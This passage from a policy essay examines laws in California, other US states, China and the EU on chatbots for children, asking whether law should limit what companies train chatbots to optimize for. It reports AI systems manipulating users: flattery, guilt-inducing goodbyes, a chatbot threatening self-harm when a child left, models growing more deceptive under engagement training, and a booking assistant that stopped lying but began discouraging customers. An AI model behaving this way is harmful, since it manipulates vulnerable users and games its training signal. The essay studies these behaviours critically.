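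The threshold of severe harm leaves out effects that are small for most children but large in total. Training for engagement could easily have such effects. If an update made 100,000 children slightly more reluctant to stop chatting, the operator might find no severe harm to any one of them. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition, by contrast, called the standard for psychological harm nearly impossible to interpret because children differ so much in development and resilience.

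### The audit duty

Operators of existing chatbots must have an independent child safety audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. A chatbot first made public after that date needs an audit before release. So does a substantial modification if the operator's own assessment shows that it increases the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032. That probably exempts most makers of companion apps and talking toys until then.

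Auditors may see all the documents they reasonably need, but the operator can make them read these on its premises and restrict note-taking. They report on whether the operator has policies and practices to comply with the law and has followed them. They don't have to report the chatbot's optimization objective, although they could encounter training records when they examine how the operator prevents flattery.

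The public will see only a high-level summary of the audit report, which the operator posts online within 90 days. The operator also sends a summary to the attorney general within 30 business days. The attorney general can request the full report for cause, but has to keep it confidential. An earlier draft would have put a redacted copy of the whole report online and let qualified researchers apply for access to audit data.

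The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill by Bauer-Kahan, takes effect by January 1, 2027. Both versions have the same schedule and revenue exemption. The version that applies if AB 1405 does not take effect by then also sets rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

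### Penalties and lawsuits

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently left memory on for 20,000 children, the maximum would be $100 million. An earlier draft would have counted every prohibited reply as a separate violation, so penalties could have been far larger for a chatbot that flattered many children many times a day.

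A harmed child can sue only over breaches of the duties on crisis response, safeguards, default settings, notices and listed behaviours. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. A family whose son slept badly and lost interest in his friends might struggle to prove serious emotional distress, even with a record of the chatbot urging him to come back.

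OpenAI supported the final version. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) lists seven requirements that the company strongly supported, including age checks, audits and tools for parents, but does not include the ban on excessive flattery. OpenAI's own rules for users under 18 already prohibited romantic engagement, encouraging emotional dependence and claiming to be human, so parts of the bill's list of behaviours required little beyond what the company had already promised.

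A year earlier, OpenAI had argued against state AI laws in general. It may have supported this one because it had changed its view, or because it thought a law it had helped to shape was better than the alternatives.

### Washington, Oregon and Colorado

Other states passed chatbot laws in 2026 that kept more of the language about engagement. Washington's HB 2225 requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent companion chatbots from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors, meaning techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" with the user. Its examples include excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use, and simulated distress when a child tries to leave.

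Washington's law combines a list of examples with a general description. A tactic that lawmakers did not foresee can still count if it prolongs an emotional relationship. A cliffhanger in a bedtime story might not count, because it prolongs use without much of a relationship. The word "designed" also makes a company's purpose relevant for some of the examples, as California's June text would have done. But the law governs techniques, so a company may still use return visits as a training reward if no prohibited technique results.

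Oregon's SB 1546 and Colorado's HB 1263 restrict rewards that arrive unpredictably and are meant to increase a minor's engagement, an idea California had dropped from SB 243. These rules suit features such as the slot-machine games that Rauh and colleagues found in the companion app Linky better than they suit conversation. A chatbot that is warm on some days and distant on others might hold a lonely teenager's attention similarly, but it is hard to say whether occasional warmth is a reward under either law, or whether anyone intended it.

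Colorado's law is broader than California's. Eichen and Leong note that it requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, whether or not it could act as a companion. A homework helper with no memory or personality could therefore fall under Colorado's law but not California's.

| Law | Wording closest to an engagement objective | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 as enacted | None | Disclosures, break reminders and crisis protocols |
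| California, Adam's Law | None | Listed behaviours, default time limits and use of data |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Techniques that "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship" | What the chatbot does |
| Oregon, SB 1546, and Colorado, HB 1263 | Unpredictable rewards meant to increase engagement | Features of the product |

### Toys and federal bills

Padilla also introduced SB 867, a bill on AI toys, in January 2026. The original version proposed a four-year moratorium on selling toys with companion chatbots, whatever the chatbots were optimized for. Even without SB 867, Adam's Law could cover toys that meet its definition of a companion chatbot. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Neither it nor the CHATBOT Act, another federal proposal, had become law when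 California's legislature passed Adam's Law on August 31, 2026.

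## China's and the European Union's rules on design goals and manipulation

California's lawmakers removed the engagement wording from their chatbot bills, but China and the European Union have rules in force that refer to an AI system's purpose. China forbids companies to design AI companions with certain goals, such as making users addicted. The EU's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation if distorting people's behaviour is the "objective, or the effect". Neither set of rules mentions return visits, session length or any other measure that a company might train on.

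### China's ban on certain design goals

On December 27, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules for "anthropomorphic" AI services, which imitate a person and interact with users emotionally. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes an unofficial translation. Article 9 barred providers from adopting any of three "design objectives": replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology, or "inducing addiction and dependency".

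The CAC and four other agencies adopted the final Interim Measures on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. The final measures kept the draft's ban. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers "must not design services to replace real social interactions" and may not aim for addiction or psychological control. This is the law firm's paraphrase, so the official wording may differ from the draft's, but the ban still concerns what a company designs for. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms similarly forbid companies to set up models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

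The clause is not easy to apply, because engineers are more likely to write in a planning document that they want a quarter of new users to be active after a month than that they want to get users addicted. If a regulator asked why they set that target, they could answer, as OpenAI's spokesperson did, that people come back to a product because it is useful. The regulator could treat the target as evidence of an aim to create dependence, but would have to argue that it shows such an aim.

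法治网's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), a commentary from the newspaper Legal Daily, explains why checking a chatbot's output is not enough. Each message may comply with the rules while the messages together amount to emotional manipulation, so regulators also have to examine the product's design and the service's goals.

The final Measures also ban "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. The draft had no ban on excessive catering. This is a behaviour rule, and a regulator could enforce it without knowing what the company wanted. However, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) gives the Chinese wording, in which damage to relationships reads like a condition on the rest of the clause. An inspector could not establish such damage from a chat log alone.

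| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design goals | No aiming to replace social contact, control psychology or induce addiction | Same ban in substance |
| Services covered | Those offering emotional interaction | Those offering ongoing emotional interaction, with tutoring and several other uses excluded |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual relatives or partners; guardian's consent for other covered services under 14 |
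| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for any interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension | The same, plus fines |

The narrower scope matters most for children's products. The final Measures exclude learning and education services, so the ban on design goals would not cover the homework tutor from the first section, even if its maker trained it only to increase return visits. The rules could still apply if the tutor became a companion. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, says the test is whether a service offers sustained emotional interaction, and gives the example of a tool that quietly adds emotional memory.

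*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticizes the Measures for unclear definitions and for not settling whom they regulate. It calls for separate duties for direct and indirect providers. That distinction would help with a toy like FoloToy's bear, whose maker wrote the instructions while another company trained the model.

### Duties on dependence, minors and data

When users show signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind them that the content comes from AI. It must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. These reminders may not help much, since labelling replies as AI-written did not significantly weaken the effect of flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

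The rule on leaving is stronger. Once a user asks to exit, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. In De Freitas and colleagues' study, the line "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept participants chatting longest. A chatbot that used it would probably break this rule, whatever the company had trained it to do.

Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or family member. They must identify minors and move them to a "minor mode" with time limits and reminders of reality. Parents can see summaries of a child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

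The rule on training data may constrain the objective more than the clause on design goals does. Geopolitechs warned that the draft's consent requirement would make users' conversations almost impossible to obtain for training. The final version requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information. Chinese privacy law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, so a company needs that consent before it trains on a 12-year-old's chats, but not necessarily before it trains on a 16-year-old's. The rule covers only model training, so a company could probably still choose between two versions of a product by counting how many children return to each.

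### Safety assessments and fines

A provider must assess the safety of its service before launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It sends the report to the provincial office of the CAC. The report includes information on training data, how long people use the service, their ages, and protections for minors. The draft would also have required the assessment to cover compliance with the article on design goals. Latham & Watkins' list of what the final assessment must contain includes safety measures in general but does not mention those goals separately.

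Provincial officials review the reports every year. If a provider has not done its assessment, officials can order one and inspect the provider's premises. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing before they list it, so the state can stop a product without proving anything about its purpose.

The fines are small. The maximum is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and twice that if the violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or the service itself, which would cost the provider of a popular app far more.

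Chen Liang, a law dean whom 郭 quotes, expects the Measures to push companies away from extreme immersion and high user "stickiness". But Latham & Watkins' advice to companies covers minor modes, parental controls, filings, user agreements and data handling, and does not include reviewing the metrics they use to train or choose their models.

### Enforcement since July

The largest companies acted before the rules took effect. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen announced that on July 15 they would withdraw their AI agents, many of them user-made characters. Tencent's Yuanbao had removed its agents on June 30. 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) quotes a researcher who links the withdrawals to long-term memory and assigned personalities, which make an agent feel like a person. Zhang thinks the platforms had too many agents to check one by one and shut down the feature to be safe. Some users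 wrote that they were heartbroken.

冯 (2026), in *拟人化互动服务之变*, followed several smaller apps for the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily. In the spring, reporters had found apps that let children skip youth mode with one tap, and characters that made sexual remarks. Local officials then had one of the apps, EchoMe, taken down for changes, and it was still unavailable in late July. Another, MoMood, suspended its service in May and later limited minors to English practice and emotional guidance. On July 20, the CAC announced that the targets of a national campaign included AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content. The app Miaowu Xiaoshouji still had sexualized characters after July 15, despite new identity checks, and one of its characters was a 16-year-old girl.

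These actions concerned vulgar content, weak age checks and unreviewed characters. None depended on what a company had trained its chatbot to maximize. Press coverage from July and August describes removals and redesigns rather than fines. Zhang says the hardest problem is the lack of a measurable standard for when an AI is "inducing addiction", so companies also have to guess.

*给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026) reports that some platforms have gone beyond reminders and now lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Yao Rong, an education professor quoted in the article, says that pop-ups and a minor mode do not prove that a platform has done its duty. In his view, regulators must also ask whether the design draws users into continued use and deepens their dependence. Regulators would need a company's training and testing records to answer that question.

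### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI practices outright. Companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For children's products, the most relevant ban is on exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

Suppose a companion app for nine-year-olds, trained to increase return visits, learns to tell children that it cries when they are away. A regulator would have to establish four things:

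1. A company placed an AI system on the EU market, put it into service or used it. Releasing the app is enough.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Many nine-year-olds believe that a machine can have feelings, and the line works on that belief.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort the child's behaviour. A training reward for return visits would help to show the objective. An A/B test in which children stayed an extra hour after hearing the line would help to show the effect. Either would do.
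4. The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. Months of lost sleep might qualify, but ten extra minutes of chat would not.

The phrase "objective, or the effect" belongs to the third condition and applies to the distortion of behaviour, not the harm. Under the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended any harm. The fourth condition, harm, is likely to be harder to prove because the evidence that chatbots harm children is still mostly correlational. However, the preamble also covers harm that accumulates over time, which suits companion chatbots better than a test applied to single messages.

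A separate ban in Article 5 covers manipulation of people of any age but has more conditions. It applies only if the system uses subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

The word "purposefully" seems to reintroduce a requirement of intent. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5, published in February 2025, interpret it more loosely. They recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques nobody intended, for instance because training on human feedback rewards them. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist is an example.

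### The Commission's examples about children

The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the conditions. In one example, an AI toy keeps children interested by offering praise and digital rewards for riskier and riskier challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, which could obviously cause physical harm.

Another example, closer to a rule on optimization objectives, is a game that analyses each child's behaviour to deliver personalized, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. The Commission treats this as exploiting children's weak self-control and their preference for immediate rewards. The guidelines also warn that systems simulating human emotions can foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they use the system.

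The homework tutor's teaser about tomorrow's surprise would almost certainly be legal under Article 5, because a child who comes back to practise fractions has suffered no significant harm. The contents list of *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, refers to the Act's "feeble safeguards" against manipulation and dependence. Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* points out that, beyond Article 5, many chatbots only have to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

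### The proposed KIDS Act

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found in May 2026 that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. The Commission has since proposed two laws that would change this.

The European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on September 17. The proposal would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on their own on certain social networks and video platforms. Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse what a child had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Companies could not automatically switch on a companion built into a social network or game,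 or encourage minors to use it.

Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train models. Yet training can produce the agreeable, human-like replies that make a chatbot feel like a friend. Companies would have to assess the risks before release, when no child has yet used the product for months. Most would also have to monitor the risks after release, but the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises, some of which make companion apps.

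### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. The act would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, but the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for some cross-border violations.

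These two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the Act's main remedy is an off switch for addictive features. According to press reports summarized in 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a draft leaked just before publication would have let users turn off features that lead to compulsive or excessive use. The draft also covered AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong interaction.

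A company can add an off switch for autoplay, but to let users turn off a behavior that a chatbot learned in training, it would have to add instructions or filters that suppress the behavior, or offer a different model. The child would also have to want to turn it off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticizes the proposal more broadly for leaving too much of the work to users.

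ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television. This objection applies more strongly to a rule that depends on what counts as addiction than to a ban on rewarding a model for return visits, because a regulator could enforce the ban without deciding whether anyone is addicted.

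A less noticed clause in the proposal could matter more for chatbots because it treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out this clause. Article 10 would prohibit interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. If a chatbot's replies count as part of its interface, a guilt-inducing goodbye that keeps a child chatting could break the law even if she never spends money.

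### What a regulator has to prove

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a regulator must show |
|---|---|---|
| China, design goals | In force | That the company designed for a banned goal |
| China, catering to users and inducing dependence | In force | The behaviour, and apparently damage to real relationships |
| AI Act, Article 5, exploiting vulnerability | In force | Distorted behaviour as the objective or the effect, plus actual or likely significant harm |
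| KIDS Act, Article 14 | Proposed | A feature or behaviour likely to create emotional dependence |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | An interface likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort consumers' economic behaviour |

Only China's clause on design goals depends on purpose alone. Article 5 covers either purpose or effect, like California's abandoned June text, but also requires significant harm. The two European proposals depend only on a design's likely effects. A company's A/B tests would be useful evidence under all five rules, since they can show both what the company was looking for and what happened to the users.

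Chinese regulators have broad but loosely defined access to such evidence. Providers must cooperate with inspections and give officials the necessary support. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms also require companies to publish the basic principles and purpose of any algorithm the rules cover. Companies write these descriptions themselves, much as American television stations wrote their own accounts of what a cartoon taught.

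The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to keep technical documentation that includes "what the model is designed to optimise for". The Commission's AI Office can request this documentation. The Act requires a similar entry for high-risk systems, which include some that schools use to evaluate students' learning. It also gives national authorities access to those systems' training and testing data.

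This comes close to a duty to disclose the optimization objective, but most companion apps fall outside it. A small company that trains another developer's model a little further on children's return visits will not usually count as the developer of a general-purpose model, and a companion app is not automatically high-risk. National authorities can still ask the company for documents when investigating a possible breach of Article 5, but the company may never have had to write down what it was optimizing for.

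## Arguments for and against legal limits on the objective

The laws in force in California and the European Union mostly leave companies free to train chatbots for return visits, provided the chatbots avoid certain behaviours or harms. The case for limiting the objective itself runs as follows:

1. Children are less able than adults to recognize and resist persuasion.
2. A system optimized for children's engagement will find whatever works on them, including manipulation.
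3. A law that bans particular behaviours leaves the system free to find substitutes.
4. The law should therefore limit what companies may optimize for.

### Whether children need more protection than adults

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes most of the rules that lawmakers have proposed, but largely accepts the first premise. In it, Alex Ambrose writes that children generally don't fully grasp long-term consequences until about 15 or 16, and that features such as random rewards and daily log-in bonuses exploit their inability to recognize manipulation. Children can also misjudge how intelligent an AI system is. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI, one of which found that children took longer answers as a sign of a smarter system.

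But adults are susceptible too. The people who stayed to argue with a chatbot that pressed them to stay, or who preferred one that flattered them, were all adults, and a confident 16-year-old may resist better than a lonely man of 50. The *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from the American children's advocacy group Fairplay, protects users of all ages for this reason.

This objection supports a wider rule rather than no rule, but there is still a reason to start with children. The law lets adults take many risks for pleasure, such as gambling, that it doesn't let a ten-year-old take. A ten-year-old also has a weaker claim than an adult to the right to choose a flattering chatbot, and the parent who picked the app usually can't find out what its maker trained it to do.

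### What training for engagement finds

In *Deception by Design*, the legal scholar Willis argues for the second premise in commerce generally: if deceiving customers is profitable, software that designs sales pages solely to maximize profit will end up deceiving them, even if nobody at the company intends it. Luguri and Strahilevitz, in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, presume that manipulative interfaces have spread because companies' private A/B tests showed that these interfaces are profitable.

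El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a similar claim on language models. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model, playing 20 different people, chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each writing model on its winning messages. They then measured five kinds of harmful behaviour, such as misdescribing a product or inventing facts. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, although they had told the models to stay truthful.

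Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9 to at most 1.4 percent. The largest change was in its social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent while the trained model won about 57 percent of contests against the original. Llama's posts were the exception, becoming both more popular and more accurate.

Llama's result shows that better work can also increase engagement. A more defensible premise is that training for engagement will produce manipulation when manipulation works better than the alternatives and nothing else in training discourages it. Neither a company nor a legislator can be sure in advance whether those conditions hold.

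Companies sometimes pursue such objectives explicitly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites leaked documents showing that Meta was training chatbots to message users first, in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

### The substitution argument

Banning individual engagement tactics can leave the pressure on a child almost unchanged if the company has another tactic that works nearly as well. Suppose the company behind a companion app finds that making a child feel guilty at bedtime raises the next-day return rate by 6 percentage points, hinting at a secret raises it by 5, and ending a story on a cliffhanger raises it by 4. If lawmakers ban the guilt, the company switches to secrets and loses only one point. If they ban secrets too, it switches to cliffhangers and loses one more.

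A simulated booking assistant stopped lying and began discouraging customers instead after Williams and colleagues filtered its training data. Human managers can make the same kind of switch. Lauren Willis argues in a 2017 article that companies can meticulously follow detailed orders about their websites and sales processes while continuing to deceive people (summary reproduced in Public Citizen's *Lauren Willis Article on Ordering Firms to Eradicate Their Own Fraud*).

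Rules written for visual interfaces can also miss tactics that work through conversation. Saha and colleagues note that Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code restricts design features that nudge children to stay online longer. One study in their review found a chatbot that threatened to harm itself when a young user tried to leave. They suggest extending the code's principle to cover this kind of pressure, which came from the chatbot's simulated distress rather than from a button.

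Some harmful conversations contain nothing that a list could sensibly ban. *Position* cites reports of users who developed delusions while talking to chatbots. Relatives who read the conversations said the users had come to treat ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence for their beliefs.

The third premise is weaker, however, if the substitutes are harmless, as they may be. If a law bans guilt, flattery and secrets, the most effective tactic left may be a good story, and a child who comes back for that suffers little harm. Lawmakers can also add to a list of banned tactics as they learn more. Fair Observer's *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* (2026) supports such a list, with continual additions, but describes banning specific outputs as "whacking moles".

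A list of banned tactics works best when a tactic is obvious and the same for everyone, and poorly when a system treats each child differently. Willis points out that the usual way to prove deception is to show an advertisement to test subjects and count how many it misleads. That method fails if software wrote the message for one person at one moment. A company can also retrain a chatbot in weeks, while California's legislature took most of 2026 to settle a single list.

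### Whether the objective is the right place to act

Companies can also switch from one objective to another, such as from return visits to hearts. Williams and colleagues warn that any form of feedback will be somewhat open to gaming, and they attribute the problem to imperfect feedback rather than to a particular training method.

Objectives are easier for a rule to cover than behaviours. Employees choose the measures used in training and testing, and these are far fewer than the sentences a chatbot might produce. A one-sentence rule could cover session length, message counts and return visits.

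Willis accepts something like the first three premises but reaches a different conclusion. In *Is time up for mandated disclosure?*, published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, she compares the problem to pollution. Governments cap a factory's emissions instead of specifying its chimney's design, and she proposes similar caps on customers' confusion. Companies could still maximize profit within those caps. She also proposes that when customers hold false beliefs about something important to a purchase, courts should presume the company that benefited caused them unless it can show otherwise.

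A cap of this kind deals with substitution well because it counts the harm however the company caused it, but it requires a way to measure harm. A regulator can find out whether customers are confused by asking what they think they bought, but there is no agreed measure of when a child has become too dependent on a chatbot. Willis limits her proposal to deception partly because society has no consensus on where fair persuasion becomes manipulation. A limit on the objective avoids that question, but it also forbids some optimization that would have done no harm.

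Others think a limit on the objective would not address the underlying problem. In *Against Engagement*, Richards and Hartzog (2024) argue that the law must address the business incentives behind engagement, including tracking-based advertising. Fair Observer calls for strict data privacy to disrupt the business model, and for large penalties for the harm that remains. It supports the Youth AI Privacy Act, a US Senate bill that would bar companies from training models on minors' personal data and from offering minors features that encourage them to spend more time on a chatbot.

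Limits on children's data would stop a company from learning what works on children in particular, but the company could still train a model on adults' return visits and then give that model to children.

### Engagement as a sign of value

ITIF argues that people like chatbots that affirm them, and that removing this quality "nullifies why many users turn to chatbots in the first place". It compares this to Instagram and Facebook, where many users preferred a personalized feed after Meta offered them a chronological one in 2023. Richards and Hartzog, who want to outlaw some engagement, agree that much of it is good, such as losing oneself in a book or using an app to learn a language.

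However, what people prefer while using a product is weak evidence that it benefits them. ITIF cites the experiments by Cheng and colleagues to show that users prefer flattery, but the flattered participants were less willing to repair their relationships. ITIF also cites the low rate of sycophancy that Anthropic found in Claude, but that rate was nearly three times as high when people asked about relationships, a subject that matters to many teenagers.

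A limit on the objective would allow a tutor to be fun, but it would make it harder for companies to make the tutor more fun. Return visits are easy to count and quickly reveal when children are bored. A large company could replace them with tests of what children have learned, but a small company might have no good substitute, so its tutor might stay dull for longer.

### Parents' choice

The libertarian Cato Institute argues that families differ too much for one rule. It asks whether a chatbot should check a user's age before saying whether Santa Claus is real, and how it should answer a child who asks who Jesus is. ITIF would let parents adjust settings for time, rewards and sycophantic language. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) criticizes a federal bill on similar grounds.

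These are good arguments against letting the state decide what a chatbot tells a child about religion. They are weaker against a limit on the objective, which would leave those answers alone. Nonnecke (2026), in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, replies that parents should not have to anticipate every new way a chatbot could manipulate their child. Ordinary parental settings can limit a child to one hour of use, but they can't change what the company trained the model to do during that hour.

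Relying on parents also leaves some children without help. ITIF itself opposes making companies keep logs of children's chats for parents, partly because some parents do not have their children's best interests in mind.

A law could limit the objective by default but let parents opt in to a version optimized for engagement, perhaps to keep a reluctant reader interested. Few companies would want to maintain two versions, so most parents might get only one.

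### Exclusion and privacy

Strict rules for minors can lead companies to shut minors out. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, by the digital rights group Public Knowledge, makes this criticism of the GUARD Act, the federal bill that would ban AI companions for minors. The group argues that the bill would let companies operate freely as long as they kept children out, instead of pushing them to make safer products for everyone. Public Knowledge prefers separate, safer chatbots for under-18s, which Character.AI offered before it ended open-ended chat for minors.

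A company facing a legal limit on its objective could exclude children instead of complying. If children bring in little money, excluding them may be cheaper than training and selecting a model for them. The risk of exclusion is largest for general chatbots and smaller for toys and reading tutors, whose makers have no other customers.

Rules for minors also affect adults' privacy. The Cato Institute points out that a company can be sure which users are under 18 only by checking everyone's age. It cites a breach at the chat service Discord that exposed about 70,000 identity documents collected to comply with a British age-check law. ITIF prefers a "child flag" that a parent switches on once in a device's settings and that apps must respect. The flag spares adults from proving their age, but it doesn't protect a child whose parents never switch it on.

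A limit on the objective that covered every user, as Fairplay's bill does, would need no age checks and would give companies no reason to exclude children. But it would also restrict products for adults who may be happy with them, and it would face more opposition. A limit only on products made for children would also need no age checks, but it would not cover general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

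### Thin evidence and moral panic

The Cato Institute groups fears about chatbots with earlier fears about dime novels, comic books and video games. ITIF objects to the word "addiction" and to comparisons with tobacco. It argues that all cigarettes contain the same harmful chemicals, while chatbots differ from one another.

The history is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether this fear is justified. A comic book publisher could not rewrite a comic overnight for each reader. If chatbots differ in how much harm they do, that is a reason to regulate how companies build them rather than treat them all alike. ITIF also acknowledges the danger, citing suicides and violence as evidence of a clear need for effective regulation.

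The objection that there is too little evidence is harder to answer. Saha and colleagues found 52 kinds of safeguard in the studies they reviewed, but researchers had evaluated only 13. No study followed children over time, and none tested a safeguard after children had a chance to find ways around it. The studies also took the AI model as given. Saha and colleagues write that "the community that studies children does not touch the model". Their review therefore provides no direct evidence on whether children fare better with a chatbot trained for something other than engagement.

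How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistaken rule would do. In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Hinduja (2026) opposes SB 867, a California bill that would ban the sale of toys with companion chatbots until 2031, arguing that a ban treats the symptom rather than the cause and would leave researchers knowing as little in 2031 as they do now. A limit on the objective would keep products on sale, so researchers could compare children before and after it. If the limit proved useless, children would have lost some improvements to their apps.

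### The alternatives compared

Suppose a companion app trained to increase return visits learns to end each evening's chat by hinting at a secret it will reveal the next day. A lonely 12-year-old comes back every night, sleeps badly and sees less of his friends. The table compares six other policies and shows what a limit on the objective would add to each.

| Policy | What it would do for this boy | What an objective rule would add |
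|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rule | Stop the hints, if the list covers them | Remove the training that taught the app to use them |
| Time limit | End each session, though he could return every night | Stop the app from learning what brings him back |
| Ban for minors | Keep him off the app, if the age check works | Protect children who get past the check |
| Liability after harm | Let his family sue, if they can show that the app caused his problems | Act before he loses sleep |
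| Duty of loyalty | Require the company to put his interests first | Give one clear example of what the duty forbids |
| Publicly funded chatbot | Offer him an alternative with no profit motive | Cover the commercial app he may still prefer |

Behaviour rules work better than limits on the objective for some other harms. In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Removing engagement from the objective would not teach a chatbot to make these referrals. A law can require them directly, and because the requirement is so specific, a company can't easily substitute another response.

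ITIF calls time limits a "blunt mandate" and notes that children can get around them by opening more accounts. Fair Observer doubts that bans work, citing Australia's attempt to keep young people off social media. Saha and colleagues add that taking a companion away does not address the loneliness that led a teenager to it. *From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) treats companion chatbots as a threat to public health. A recall removes a product only after it has proved dangerous, so it falls between a ban and a lawsuit.

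With liability, lawmakers don't have to predict how a chatbot will cause harm. Fair Observer wants penalties like those in AB 2, a California social media bill that would set damages at $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the actual damages if that is more. But Public Knowledge argues that an occasional lawsuit, a nuisance to a company as large as OpenAI, could ruin a small team that releases an open model. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to remain in use under licence, with Disney opening the bidding at $20 million.

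That group and Nonnecke both want a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to minors. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill, would add a state-overseen safety evaluation before release, covering harms that include emotional dependency. ITIF objects that such duties are vague and would lead nervous companies to block helpful conversations about subjects such as eating disorders. A limit on the objective is narrower and would give companies less reason to block these conversations, because it does not depend on what a conversation is about.

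A duty of loyalty concerns conflicts of interest. A doctor earns more if a patient keeps coming back but must still tell the patient when treatment is over. Richards and Hartzog would apply a similar duty to digital services. They define wrongful engagement as processing data or designing tools to influence, in an unfair, deceptive or abusive way, how much people use a service. The secrets at bedtime could well qualify as wrongful engagement, even if no legislator had thought of them.

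A duty of loyalty can be hard to apply because a company would have to judge a child's best interests before a court reviewed its judgement. For example, a boy may want to stay up to hear a chatbot's secret when his mother wants him asleep. The Cato Institute lists a "duty of loyalty" among its objections to a North Carolina chatbot bill, which it considers more extreme than California's SB 243. A legislature could adopt the general duty and also state that training a children's product to encourage return visits breaches it.

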